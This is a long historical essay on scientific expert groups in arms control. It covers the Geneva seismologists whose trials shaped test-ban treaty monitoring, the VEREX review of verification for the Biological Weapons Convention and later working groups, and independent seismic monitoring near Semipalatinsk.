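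The experts elected their own chairmen, first Ulf Ericsson of Sweden, who served until his death in 1982, and then Dahlman. Frode Ringdal of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR was the scientific secretary and compiled the drafts. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, records that he held the post for all twenty years.

Under its mandate, the group had to seek consensus, but any expert who disagreed could add a separate view, so no single member could block a report. In practice the experts avoided open dissent and adopted the 1984 report unanimously. They agreed on the main text and on the appendices that contained recommendations or instructions. Other appendices contained summaries of national studies, which reflected only the views of the countries that submitted them.

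After each session the group sent a progress report to the conference, which approved the date of the next session and decided on new mandates. The governments that had appointed the experts therefore also received their findings and would have to negotiate any treaty.

### The design on paper

To locate an earthquake or an explosion, analysts compare the times at which its waves reach different stations. If the event happens at time *t*₀ and depth *h*, its first wave reaches station *i* at time

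*t*ᵢ = *t*₀ + *T*(*Δ*ᵢ, *h*),

where *Δ*ᵢ is the station's distance from the event and *T* is the travel time, which seismologists look up in standard tables. The unknowns are latitude, longitude, depth and *t*₀, so analysts need at least four arrival times, and more to reduce the error. They also have to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event, a step called association. Depth is especially useful, because an event tens of kilometres down cannot be a nuclear test.

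A full recording of the ground's movement takes up far more space than a signal's arrival time, so the group divided the data into two levels. For Level I, each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal it detected, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. A weak event required eight measurements and a strong one 52. For Level II, a station would send the recorded waveform itself, but only when a country asked for it because an event looked interesting.

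This was a sensible design for the technology of the 1970s. According to Console, a telex line carried 80 bits a second, which is less than a megabyte a day in continuous use. The treaty's monitoring system now handles 36 gigabytes a day. The group planned to send the Level I data over the network that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) used to exchange weather reports.

The group described the system in its first report, in March 1978. More than 50 stations would send data to international centres, which would process the data and distribute the results to every participating state.

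### Bargaining inside the technical work

The experts' published reports contain little about how they reached agreement, but Peter Basham, a Canadian member, described some of the bargaining in confidential reports to his own government. The longest argument in his *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977) is over the number of data centres. Several delegates said that one was enough on scientific grounds. The Dutch delegate added that any need for more would be a political requirement, which should not concern the group. The Soviet experts wanted a centre in the USSR, so there had to be more than one. The final draft proposed several centres "in order to achieve a reliability acceptable to all", and nobody objected.

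The Soviet experts also asked for an extra calculation of what the network would detect if all its stations were at least as good as an average modern one. The calculation was easy and scientifically respectable. Basham assumed that they wanted an optimistic figure to support their government's position that a ban needed no foreign inspectors. He was guessing at their motives, and his own government also had a position to protect, but the example shows how experts could pursue a political aim by choosing what to calculate.

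The group removed some material. An early draft of the appendix on explosive yield compared the American and Soviet test sites. By the summer of 1977, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun their own talks on a test ban, and Basham learned that the Swedes, who were responsible for the appendix, had decided not to press anything controversial. They deleted the comparison. In 1987, US agencies disagreed about the same difference between the sites.

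The experts left the final identification of events to individual governments. *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977) describes the Soviet, American and British positions on this as much the same. The international centres would collect and process data, and each country would decide whether an event had been a nuclear test. The Finns and Norwegians seemed to want a much more powerful centre, but Basham thought they had not worked out how it would operate in practice.

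At the same meeting, the Western experts were still waiting for information on Soviet stations. John Filson, an American who hoped to get some Soviet records, suggested half-seriously that everyone send sample seismograms to Basham, who would measure the background noise at each station in the same way. The Soviet expert, Ivan Passetchnik, replied that this would be far too much work for Basham.

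In 1977 the experts could not agree on when to test the design. Norway wanted to start planning a trial immediately and have results by the end of 1978. The Soviet Union proposed holding one only after a treaty had entered into force. The group put off the details and did not run a full trial until 1984.

### Three trials

The first trial, the Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test (GSETT-1), covered signals recorded between 15 October and 14 December 1984. Stations sent only Level I measurements over the weather network to experimental centres, which kept issuing bulletins until mid-January. The experts told the Conference on Disarmament (1986) that the trial had been very successful. They reported that the weather network had carried the measurements without distortion in many parts of the world and that most of the procedures had worked, though some needed more development.

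The group's 1984 report had already found that most of the good stations were in the northern hemisphere, that many still recorded in analogue form, and that extracting the measurements took a lot of staff time. The experts declined to update their 1978 estimates of what the network could detect, because they thought only a trial of the complete system would give an accurate answer.

By March 1986, fifteen months after the first trial, the experts had not finished their detailed report on it and disagreed over what to do next. Some delegations said that the group's work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty and should take account of the conference's agenda item on a test ban. Others said that this went beyond the group's scientific responsibilities. The disagreement continued the argument of 1976.

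Later in 1986, the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange waveforms as well as measurements, and the following year the group agreed to test this. The main phase of this test, GSETT-2, ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991. The results, which the experts sent to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), show a much larger exercise, in which 34 countries supplied data over 42 days from 60 stations, including 12 arrays (groups of linked seismographs). National centres sent about 500 megabytes to four international centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington.

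The communications worked well, but the analysis had problems. Analysts matched fewer than half of the 65,000 reported signals to an event. About a fifth of the signals arrived after the deadline, and the centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. Final bulletins were planned to take seven days but generally took a day or two longer, and a few were at least fifteen days late. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts and rock bursts, while coverage of Africa and South America remained thin.

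The four centres also disagreed with one another, although they exchanged their results every day. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres, and 60 per cent by at least three. The political compromise of 1977 had produced a technical problem, because a government that disliked one centre's bulletin might find a more convenient one from another.

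After fifteen years, the group had still not evaluated how well its data could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The experts called this crucially important for governments and said the new data finally gave them a common basis for starting. Until then, they had tested detection, location and communication, which their governments could agree on.

For GSETT-3 the experts replaced the four centres with one, a prototype in Arlington, Virginia. The Soviet Union, which had insisted on more than one centre, no longer existed. The network planned in 1994 had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, and more than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff. The centre collected data in real time and produced automatic bulletins, which analysts then reviewed. From January 1995 to February 2000 its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 50 a day. Scientists from many countries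 worked there, and the American and international earthquake services used its bulletins to improve their own.

Console's account of this trial is almost entirely favourable, as one might expect from a former member. But the centre ran continuously for five years, and the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna took over its software in stages, finishing in 2002.

### What the negotiators took and what they decided

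Formal negotiations on a test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, a month after the General Assembly had backed them unanimously. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by a British disarmament research group, names Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico as the chair and gives the text of the mandate, which required negotiators to take the experts' work into account. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), dated 25 March, covers seismic monitoring and the coming trial in 28 pages.

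The seismic part of the treaty's system is close to what the experts had tested.

| | Seismic stations | International data centres | Waveforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's 1978 design | more than 50 | more than one | on request |
| GSETT-2 (1991) | 60 | four | sent daily, with more on request |
| GSETT-3 (plan of 1994) | 58 primary, 93 auxiliary | one | in real time from primary stations |
| Treaty (1996) | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | one | continuous from primary stations, on request from auxiliary ones |

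The negotiators also wrote the experts' division of labour into the treaty. The data centre may screen out events that look natural, but each member state judges for itself what an event was.

They had to settle many other matters without the group. They added three monitoring networks, modelled on the seismic one, to detect sound waves in the air and sea and to collect radioactive particles and gases. They banned every nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones, although the group had worked since 1979 on the assumption that a separate protocol would cover these. The 1963 talks had failed partly over a yearly quota of inspections in the USSR. The 1996 treaty has no quota, but at least 30 of the 51 states on its executive council must approve each inspection that a member requests. The treaty also does not specify the smallest explosion that the system must detect, so each government can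 judge for itself whether the monitoring is adequate.

### Preparation or substitute

The experts' preparation probably saved time for the negotiators, who finished in under three years. The group had needed four years to get from agreeing on its second trial to running it, so a committee that began with no design in 1994 could hardly have tested a worldwide network before the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Instead, the negotiators had a working prototype from their second year. Governments also had people who knew the system well, and many of the group's members later worked for the treaty organisation or represented their countries there.

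But the negotiators could have signed a treaty with less preparation, and they did so for part of the system. The other three networks had not gone through twenty years of international trials, and the prototype centre handled only seismic data when it opened. Governments that wanted a treaty were willing to accept these networks and finish developing them later.

The technical work does not explain why negotiations began when they did. The experts had described a network of more than 50 stations in 1978, almost sixteen years before the conference opened formal talks. In between, the Cold War ended. Kazakhstan's Semipalatinsk test site, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 tests, closed in August 1991, less than three months after GSETT-2, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. Politics also determined the pace of the talks. Marín Bosch tried to finish them before a major conference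 on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the spring of 1995. The Acronym Institute reports that the nuclear powers prevented this, and that France and China had domestic reasons for delay. Both countries carried out more tests before the negotiations ended.

The evidence only partly supports Mexico's suspicion that technical work would become a substitute for negotiation. Between 1977 and 1980 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated on a ban while the experts were meeting, and the Swedish experts dropped awkward material because of those talks. The suspicion fits the 1980s better. The three-way talks had ended without a treaty, and governments that did not want a complete ban could keep sending seismologists to Geneva at very little political risk, because the group's mandate committed them to nothing. However, there is no evidence that those governments would have negotiated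 a ban if the group had not existed. The group probably had little influence on whether governments wanted a treaty, but gave them a tested design once they did.

Good monitoring has not brought the test ban treaty into force either. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The nine countries include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

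### Attempts to do the same for nuclear disarmament

Verifying nuclear disarmament means checking that a state has dismantled the warheads it promised to and has not hidden others. Experts in this field have fewer chances to practise than the seismologists had. Earthquakes tested the whole seismic network every day, and most of the data were not secret. Only governments with nuclear weapons can supply real warheads for a trial. A measurement precise enough to prove that an object is a warhead may also reveal how it works, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers it recognises from helping other countries to build such weapons.

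Some governments began working on these problems outside the UN, in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched it in 2014. Yuma News Now's *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) Side Event* reports on a presentation to UN delegates in 2017, towards the end of the partnership's first phase, with speakers from Argentina, Japan, Sweden and Britain. The partners had spent that phase training people and improving their technical understanding. Such a partnership can start work without the approval of governments that oppose it, but those governments do not have to consider its results.

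The UN meanwhile convened two groups of governmental experts, which reported in 2019 and 2023. The second group discussed the concepts behind verification, how to help more countries take part, and whether to set up a group of scientific and technical experts, according to the summary of the United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). Both groups were forums for discussion and had no stations or data centres like those the seismologists had used to test their ideas.

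Brazil and Norway took up the idea of a scientific group in a draft resolution of October 2024, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 164 votes to one, with one abstention. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to report to the next session on "possible options" for creating the group, but did not create it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) sent the paragraph containing this request to all member states.

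The Assembly went further in 2025 with resolution 80/53, which provides for a group and a report. In the resolution's closing paragraphs, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Assembly tells the Secretary-General to pass the report to all member states and several UN bodies, and invites the Conference on Disarmament to "reflect on the report as appropriate". The seismologists had a stronger link to negotiations because they reported directly to the Geneva conference, which renewed their mandate and later negotiated the treaty.

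In October 2026, UN disarmament official Adedeji Ebo told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the group would study approaches to nuclear verification. PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire* reports that the UN had by then named 21 experts. The Assembly had put the subject on its 2026 agenda, and the committee was still holding its thematic debate on nuclear weapons, which comes before the votes on resolutions.

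The lopsided vote of 2024 is a poor guide to how much support the group will have. A government could vote to study the options without agreeing to give anyone access to its warheads, much as governments in 1976 could send a seismologist without accepting the network. The European Leadership Network found that some states consider detailed work on verification premature until there is a treaty to verify. Nuclear-armed states have another reason for caution, because experts from countries without nuclear weapons may want to study classified measurements.

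Other governments may worry, as Mexico did in 1976, that technical study will replace disarmament. The European Union, whose members all voted for the 2024 resolution in committee, seemed to have this in mind when it wrote that verification "is not an end in itself". Supporters also accept that the subject is not purely technical. A commentary in InDepthNews that favoured the group called verification "an essential political element" of disarmament because it prepares the ground for agreements.

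The new experts have a less clearly defined task than the seismologists did. In 1976 the seismologists knew that a test ban would forbid nuclear explosions, even though they didn't know when it would come. No comparable agreement on warheads is under negotiation. New START has expired, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed.

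## The 1992–93 expert group on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention

A test ban forbids any nuclear explosion, but whether an activity violates the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 depends largely on its purpose. Parties may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins unless prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes justify the kind and the amount. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, even though the bacteria may be identical.

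The convention has no inspection system. In September 1991 its parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), to look for measures that might verify it. The group finished its work in 1993 and cautiously endorsed some measures. Governments then spent years negotiating a protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

### Small quantities and ordinary equipment

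Microbes multiply, so a government that wants biological weapons can keep a small seed culture and grow more later instead of holding a large stockpile. This makes it hard to set a limit on how much of an agent a government may hold.

Volker Beck, a German expert who led VEREX's consultations on the subject, described two ways to set a limit on the quantity of an agent. One was to estimate how much an army would need, as American and Russian papers had tried to do. Beck expected this to lead to long arguments, because the answer depends on the military scenario and because biotechnology had made the data from old weapons programmes out of date. He preferred to find out how much of each agent the world was producing for lawful purposes and use those figures as background for judging a suspicious case. For an agent with no commercial use, such as smallpox virus, governments might set a threshold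 for research.

Equipment also reveals little, because the fermenters and freeze-dryers in a weapons plant could equally belong to a vaccine factory. A microbiology building has no distinctive signature from outside, so the experts rated the chance of detecting a violation by satellite as low.

A list of dangerous agents would help inspectors decide what to test for, and many of the measures VEREX considered could not work without one. But any list would need regular revision, and a government could choose an agent that was not on it.

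### Twenty-one measures and six criteria

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) reproduces the group's mandate. Governments wanted measures that could determine whether a state was making or keeping banned agents, or weapons and equipment for delivering them. They suggested six criteria for judging each measure. The first three deal mainly with how well the measure works, and the others with what it requires and whom it affects.

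Any party to the convention could send experts, and 42 did for the third session. The group included diplomats and officials as well as microbiologists. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador, chaired it. Edward Lacey, a senior verification official at the US government's arms control agency, led the US delegation, according to an official American summary posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993).

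The group held four sessions in Geneva, each lasting about two weeks. In the spring of 1992 it listed every measure delegations suggested, without judging whether any would be useful. That winter it described how each one worked. It evaluated them in May and June 1993 and wrote its report in September.

Individual experts, serving in a personal capacity, introduced the measures and drafted the evaluations. The whole group then had to adopt each evaluation by consensus. The group revised its list of measures in the second session, after consultations that began from the principle that nobody's measure would be deleted. The revised list still had 21 measures, 12 off-site and nine on-site.

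| Type | Off-site | On-site |
|---|---|---|
| Information and visits | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers and production; multilateral information sharing; exchange visits | Exchange visits under international arrangements |
| Declarations | Declarations, including notifications of new events | |
| Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based sensors | |
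| Inspections | Sampling and identification; observation; auditing of records | Interviewing; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing of records; sampling and identification; medical examination |
| Continuous monitoring | | By instruments; by personnel |

Some of the verification measures are far more intrusive than others. Surveillance of publications needs only a few specialists and a database. Continuous monitoring by personnel would keep people at a site around the clock, with access to its archives and staff files, and the experts expected it to be very expensive. Medical examiners might find that workers had been exposed to an unusual agent or vaccinated against it, unless the site's managers had temporarily brought in substitute staff.

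The group borrowed the concepts of sensitivity and specificity from diagnostic testing. A measure's sensitivity was the chance that it would detect a violation when one occurred. Its specificity was the chance that it would not report a violation when there was none, so a highly specific measure gives few false alarms. The evaluations of individual measures describe both in words such as "low" and "reasonably high". Unlike the seismologists, the biologists had no physical model for calculating these chances and no agreed quantity to detect.

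VEREX also had no field trials comparable to the seismic group's worldwide ones. It heard about two small exercises, one by the Netherlands and Canada in a large vaccine plant and one by Britain in a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three countries reported that inspectors had not compromised commercial secrets. This was useful evidence, but it came from the governments that had organised the exercises.

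### Declarations and on-site sampling against the criteria

Annabelle Duncan of Australia drafted the evaluation of declarations, regular reports that every state would have to submit. Patrice Binder of France drafted the one on on-site sampling, in which inspectors collect material and identify the organisms in it.

| Criterion | Declarations | On-site sampling and identification |
|---|---|---|
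| Information provided | A baseline on development, production and stockpiling, which may be incomplete or false | The identity of an agent, sometimes very precisely, but usually not the quantity |
| Telling banned from permitted work | Impossible from declarations alone | Possible in some cases |
| Resolving doubts about compliance | Helpful once regular returns have shown a country's normal pattern | Sometimes decisive, and repeat tests can settle disputes |
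| Technology, staff and equipment | Little new equipment, but many people to translate and compare returns | Many available methods, trained samplers and a secure chain of custody |
| Cost, law, safety and organisation | Depends on what states must declare; may need a central body | Simple tests are fairly cheap, but a dedicated laboratory could be very costly |
| Effect on lawful work and trade secrets | Little disruption; some returns could contain commercial data | Possible contamination of a product and loss of valuable data |

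A declaration cannot expose a violation by itself, because no government would report one, so Duncan rated its sensitivity as low. She rated its specificity as reasonably high, since an honest declaration is unlikely to make an innocent country look guilty. Declarations are useful mainly because inspectors can compare them with other information. If a state leaves out a laboratory that others know about, it has to explain the omission. A state that promptly reports a disease outbreak may prevent an accusation.

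The experts did not settle what states should declare. Proposals included biological defence programmes, vaccine plants, outdoor trials with aerosols, and "unusual" outbreaks of disease, which nobody had defined. Countries that closely regulate their drug companies would already have the information, while others might submit incomplete declarations for innocent reasons. Some experts also worried that publishing the names of laboratory staff would expose them to attacks by terrorists or animal rights activists. Even so, Duncan's evaluation gave declarations "a high status in terms of potential utility", and rapporteurs on other measures named declarations more often than any other measure as useful to combine with their own.

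Sampling comes closer to direct evidence. Genetic methods can identify an organism from a very small sample, even if it has been killed for safe transport. If the state disputes the result, a second laboratory can check it by another method.

A positive test result does not show why the organism was at the site. People there may have a lawful reason to hold it, or it may live naturally in the local soil, so inspectors need reference samples from the surrounding area. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the inspectors may have sampled the wrong place or the amount present may have been below the test's detection limit. They can also carry only a limited number of tests, which makes an unexpected agent difficult to find.

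Companies worry about this precision because a sample that identifies a weapon could also reveal a commercially valuable strain. Binder wrote that inspectors must protect such information, but warned that companies and governments should not use this concern "as a pretext for concealing prohibited activities".

### What combinations could add

No measure met the second criterion by itself, so the group considered how measures would work together, using five combinations as examples. One combined declarations with information sharing, satellite surveillance and visual inspection. Another combined interviews, visual inspection, equipment checks, auditing and sampling in a single on-site inspection.

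The experts assumed that a combination of verification measures generally has the strengths and weaknesses of its parts added together. They set this cumulative effect aside and looked only for synergy, an effect that differs from the sum, which they found in some cases. For example, if a country's declared imports match what its trading partners report, that is a good sign of compliance, and a mismatch gives inspectors a specific question to ask. The experts also warned that some combinations might make the measures' limitations worse.

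A hypothetical example shows why this left governments without the figure they most needed. Suppose one of 1,000 biological sites is breaking the treaty, and a measure has a 50 per cent chance of flagging that site and a 5 per cent chance of flagging each of the others. It would produce about 50 false alarms. Now suppose a second, independent measure with the same error rates is added.

| Rule for sending inspectors | Chance of flagging the guilty site | Expected false alarms |
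|---|---|---|
| First measure flags the site | 50% | 50 |
| Either measure flags it | 75% | 97 |
| Both measures flag it | 25% | 2.5 |

Requiring both measures to agree almost eliminates false alarms but halves the chance of catching the violator. VEREX could not offer governments a table of such trade-offs to choose from because it lacked the error rates. It also stated that its five examples were not proposals for a verification regime, because designing one was outside its mandate.

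### A conclusion that everyone could sign

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts gave its main conclusion in the last paragraph of its findings. It considered, from a scientific and technical standpoint, that "some of the potential verification measures" would "contribute to strengthening ...". It added that "appropriate and effective verification could reinforce the Convention".

Most of that wording came from the governments. The 1991 mandate had already referred to strengthening the convention's effectiveness, improving its implementation, and reinforcing it through effective verification. The experts added the word "appropriate" and the finding that some measures would contribute, but did not specify which measures or how much they would contribute.

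The consensus rule probably explains much of this vagueness. The group also found that reliance "could not be placed on any single measure" to separate banned from permitted work, so both supporters and opponents of a verification treaty could find something to quote in the report. In a single paragraph, the group gave the measures two different aims. They might help to resolve doubts about compliance, and they would enhance "confidence, through increased transparency", which is a much easier standard to meet. American officials had argued before VEREX began that nobody could verify the convention effectively, and nothing in the report required them to change their minds.

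Politics had also shaped the criteria. Governments had told the experts to consider each measure's effect on industry, scientific cooperation and commercial secrets. But the mandate did not specify how to weigh these effects against the ability to detect a violation, how likely detection had to be, or how large a violation had to be to matter. Two experts could therefore agree on every entry in an evaluation and still rank the measures differently.

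Delegations used the last criterion to raise an older dispute. Under Article X, parties undertake to share biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. In the report, delegations recalled this commitment and added that nobody should use the convention to restrict peaceful transfers. This point had more to do with export controls than with technical questions such as whether sampling could identify a biological agent.

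The list of working papers gives some idea of national priorities. The United States submitted two papers on costs, one covering on-site inspections and the other its permanent monitoring post at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. Britain wrote about commercial confidentiality during sampling, and Iran about the need to promote global health. The group said very little about the other half of its mandate, weapons and means of delivery, beyond recording that some papers mentioned them.

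### The protocol and its rejection

VEREX had to agree on its report by consensus, but a simple majority of the convention's parties could call a conference to consider it. The parties met in Geneva in September 1994. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), which gives the chairman's personal views, describes the meeting as the first opportunity to "integrate political considerations" with the experts' report.

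The conference created another body, the Ad Hoc Group, to negotiate. The group was to consider "appropriate measures including possible verification measures" and draft proposals, according to CBW Events (2024), a reporting service run by the researcher Richard Guthrie. This wording let governments begin negotiating without first agreeing whether the talks were about verification. They had still not agreed in March 1997, when a draft on declarations from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) put "verification" in square brackets before "protocol", the usual sign that delegations have not agreed on a word.

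In the spring of 2001 Tóth, who was by then chairing the negotiations, proposed a compromise text that drew on several measures VEREX had examined. States would have declared certain facilities, an international organisation would have visited some of them at random, and a state that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation. The draft also provided for a committee on peaceful cooperation, a priority for the non-aligned countries.

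On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes, and gave several reasons.

He objected on technical grounds that an approach that had worked for other weapons would not work for biology. He said that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a determined cheat. VEREX's findings partly support him. The experts had rated declarations as poor at detecting violations, and they had found no measure that could be relied on alone. But they had concluded that some measures would help, and the protocol combined several of them. Governments had never asked the experts to judge whether such a combination would be adequate.

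The commercial objection was that visits would put confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had pressed this point throughout the talks. Its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine or random visits to companies that were not under suspicion, but would accept investigations of specific allegations with strong safeguards. A company could lose a production strain or the details of a process, and news of a visit by weapons inspectors might damage its reputation even if they found nothing.

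VEREX had taken the risk to companies' secrets seriously but had not resolved it. The two trial inspections suggested that managers could give inspectors useful access and still protect their secrets. But two exercises were very little evidence for asking a whole industry to accept visits, and the experts had said that the problem needed more work.

The security objections went furthest beyond what the experts' report covered. Mahley argued that the protocol would expose sensitive information about American defences against biological attack, and the United States also feared it would weaken export controls. VEREX had noted in a single sentence that any measure should protect national security needs. Its scientists could say what a visitor to a defence laboratory might see, but only governments could decide how much that would harm their security.

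The negotiations worked by consensus and stopped soon afterwards. That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. A better technical report seems unlikely to have saved the protocol, because only one of the main objections was about detection. But the 1993 report had made that objection easy to raise, since it did not estimate what any set of measures would detect.

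### Verification returns to the agenda in 2022

The parties did not agree to take up verification again until their December 2022 review conference, when they set up a working group to consider seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific developments and international cooperation. In a statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the US government welcomed a new "expert-led process".

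In practice, diplomats do most of the negotiating. The working group also has a broader task than VEREX, which only had to describe its work. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt conclusions and recommendations by consensus. A review conference, or an earlier special conference, would then decide what to do about them.

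The BWC Working Group held its sixth session from 11 to 22 August 2025, when the convention had 189 parties, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). During the session, the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, circulated a first combined draft of the final report. Delegations went through it line by line, marking text green once they had agreed to it formally and yellow once they had agreed informally.

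By the end of the ninth session, on 21 August 2026, 93.5 per cent of the draft was green or yellow. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), because delegations accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they do not, nobody is bound by the parts. On the first day, Meyer told delegations "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody" after several refused to turn yellow paragraphs green, although they had approved the same words informally.

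The draft would set up another open-ended working group on verification, and governments are negotiating its mandate more than thirty years after VEREX. Delegations spent part of the August session on what the group might discuss and whether any arrangement it considered could be "legally binding", a term the United States had questioned. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. Delegations settled most of the list of topics by borrowing language from the convention's prohibitions.

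Guthrie reports broad support for the draft, though Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Some of the hardest disputes are about economic sanctions, denials of export licences and who may pay into a fund for cooperation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The working group's tenth session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, is its last before it reports to the review conference in 2027.

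### A science body for every state or for a few

The draft report would also give the convention a permanent source of scientific advice. Meyer told delegations in August that researchers had reportedly used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and that governments might fall behind such developments. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, argued for a credible and independent body that would serve all parties, whatever their scientific resources.

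Governments have disagreed over who should sit on such an expert group. If every party can send an expert, as with VEREX, no government can complain that others wrote the advice without it. But it is hard to draft a technical paper in a meeting open to 189 states, and many delegations in Geneva usually have only one person available. A small committee could work faster, but most countries would have nobody on it and might distrust what it wrote.

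The working group's answer is a hybrid, which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes as an open-ended body for broad participation and a smaller committee for detailed technical work. According to CBW Events (2026), delegations decided in February 2026 that the smaller body, the Reporting Committee, would have up to 25 members, so at most about one party in eight could have an expert on it.

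That moved the argument to how to choose the 25 members. One proposal in February was for the chair of the mechanism to compile a list in consultation with the parties. In August most delegations, but not the United States, were ready to accept a text on geographical and gender balance. There is more agreement that members should serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, and should declare conflicts of interest, although delegations could not agree on what should happen to someone who conceals one. According to a separate February report from CBW Events (2026), all the parties will share the committee's costs through their regular contributions, so an expert from a poor country should not need a sponsor.

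Delegations have also argued about whether the scientists must reach consensus. Some want consensus reports, which could repeat the problem of 1993, when the experts agreed on a sentence that committed nobody to much. CBW Events (2026) reported after a debate in February that many of those delegations would still accept a report that set out conflicting views side by side. Meyer was among those who recognised that a scientific determination is different from a political one. He set the role of consensus aside at the August session because delegations were too far apart.

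The larger body would pass reports to the parties every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation every five years. The scientists would thus report more often than VEREX, which was dissolved after a single report. But delegations have tied the science body to a parallel mechanism for international cooperation, and have rearranged the draft so that the two decisions have the same structure. The scientists may therefore have to wait for an agreement on aid and trade before starting work.

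## Independent seismologists and the US National Academies on test-ban monitoring

The Geneva experts answered questions that governments had negotiated in advance. Two other groups of scientists assessed nuclear test monitoring on different terms. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that campaigned for a test ban, arranged for US seismologists to put instruments near the main Soviet test site. After the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, the National Academies, private scholarly bodies that advise the federal government, twice reviewed the technical questions for Washington.

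### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 for three seismic stations around each country's principal test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the main purpose as showing that verification "is not an obstacle to a nuclear test moratorium or ban". The campaigners had therefore reached their political conclusion before anyone installed an instrument. They also hoped to improve estimates of the size of Soviet tests, which US agencies were arguing about.

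Seismologists from universities in San Diego, Reno and Boulder did the fieldwork with Soviet colleagues. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that the team set up the first station on 9 July. The paper has sixteen authors, including Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who had negotiated the agreement. But one of the seismologists said in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that he himself had no "political ax to grind" and that it was a political matter whether technical doubts stood in the way of a treaty. He suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science but thought the measurements were worth making anyway.

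The Soviet Union had already suspended its own tests when the stations opened, so at first there were no nuclear explosions to record. The scientists could still gather new information about background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, earlier regional recordings came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed geologically active zones on the way. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to measure how sensitive the stations were. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing that year but had the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests.

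The project showed that Moscow would let foreigners run sensitive equipment near a secret site for months. The decision came from the Soviet state as well as its scientists. *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), a document dated 9 July, instructs the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the government supported the agreement. By that October all three Soviet stations were running, but the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that US officials would not let Soviet scientists visit the planned sites near the Nevada test site, because the scientists did not represent their government.

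Three stations around a known test site could not show whether anyone would detect a secret test elsewhere. The Reagan administration continued to argue that a ban would be impossible to verify.

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments ran their own trial, the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other measure one nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into the ground close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable was crushed. Scientists could then compare this figure with the seismic signal.

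The official experiment gave scientists much closer access than the private project, but only for two explosions. It also addressed a narrower question: whether a large test exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It was not designed to find small, hidden tests. Its effect was more direct, as the governments agreed on new verification rules for that treaty and ratified it in 1990. NRDC could start work without a treaty or much help from Washington, but its results committed neither government to anything.

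### The Senate's refusal and the request for advice

President Clinton sent the comprehensive test ban treaty to the Senate in 1997. It needed 67 votes to pass, but on 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group that supports the treaty, fear of undetected tests contributed to the defeat.

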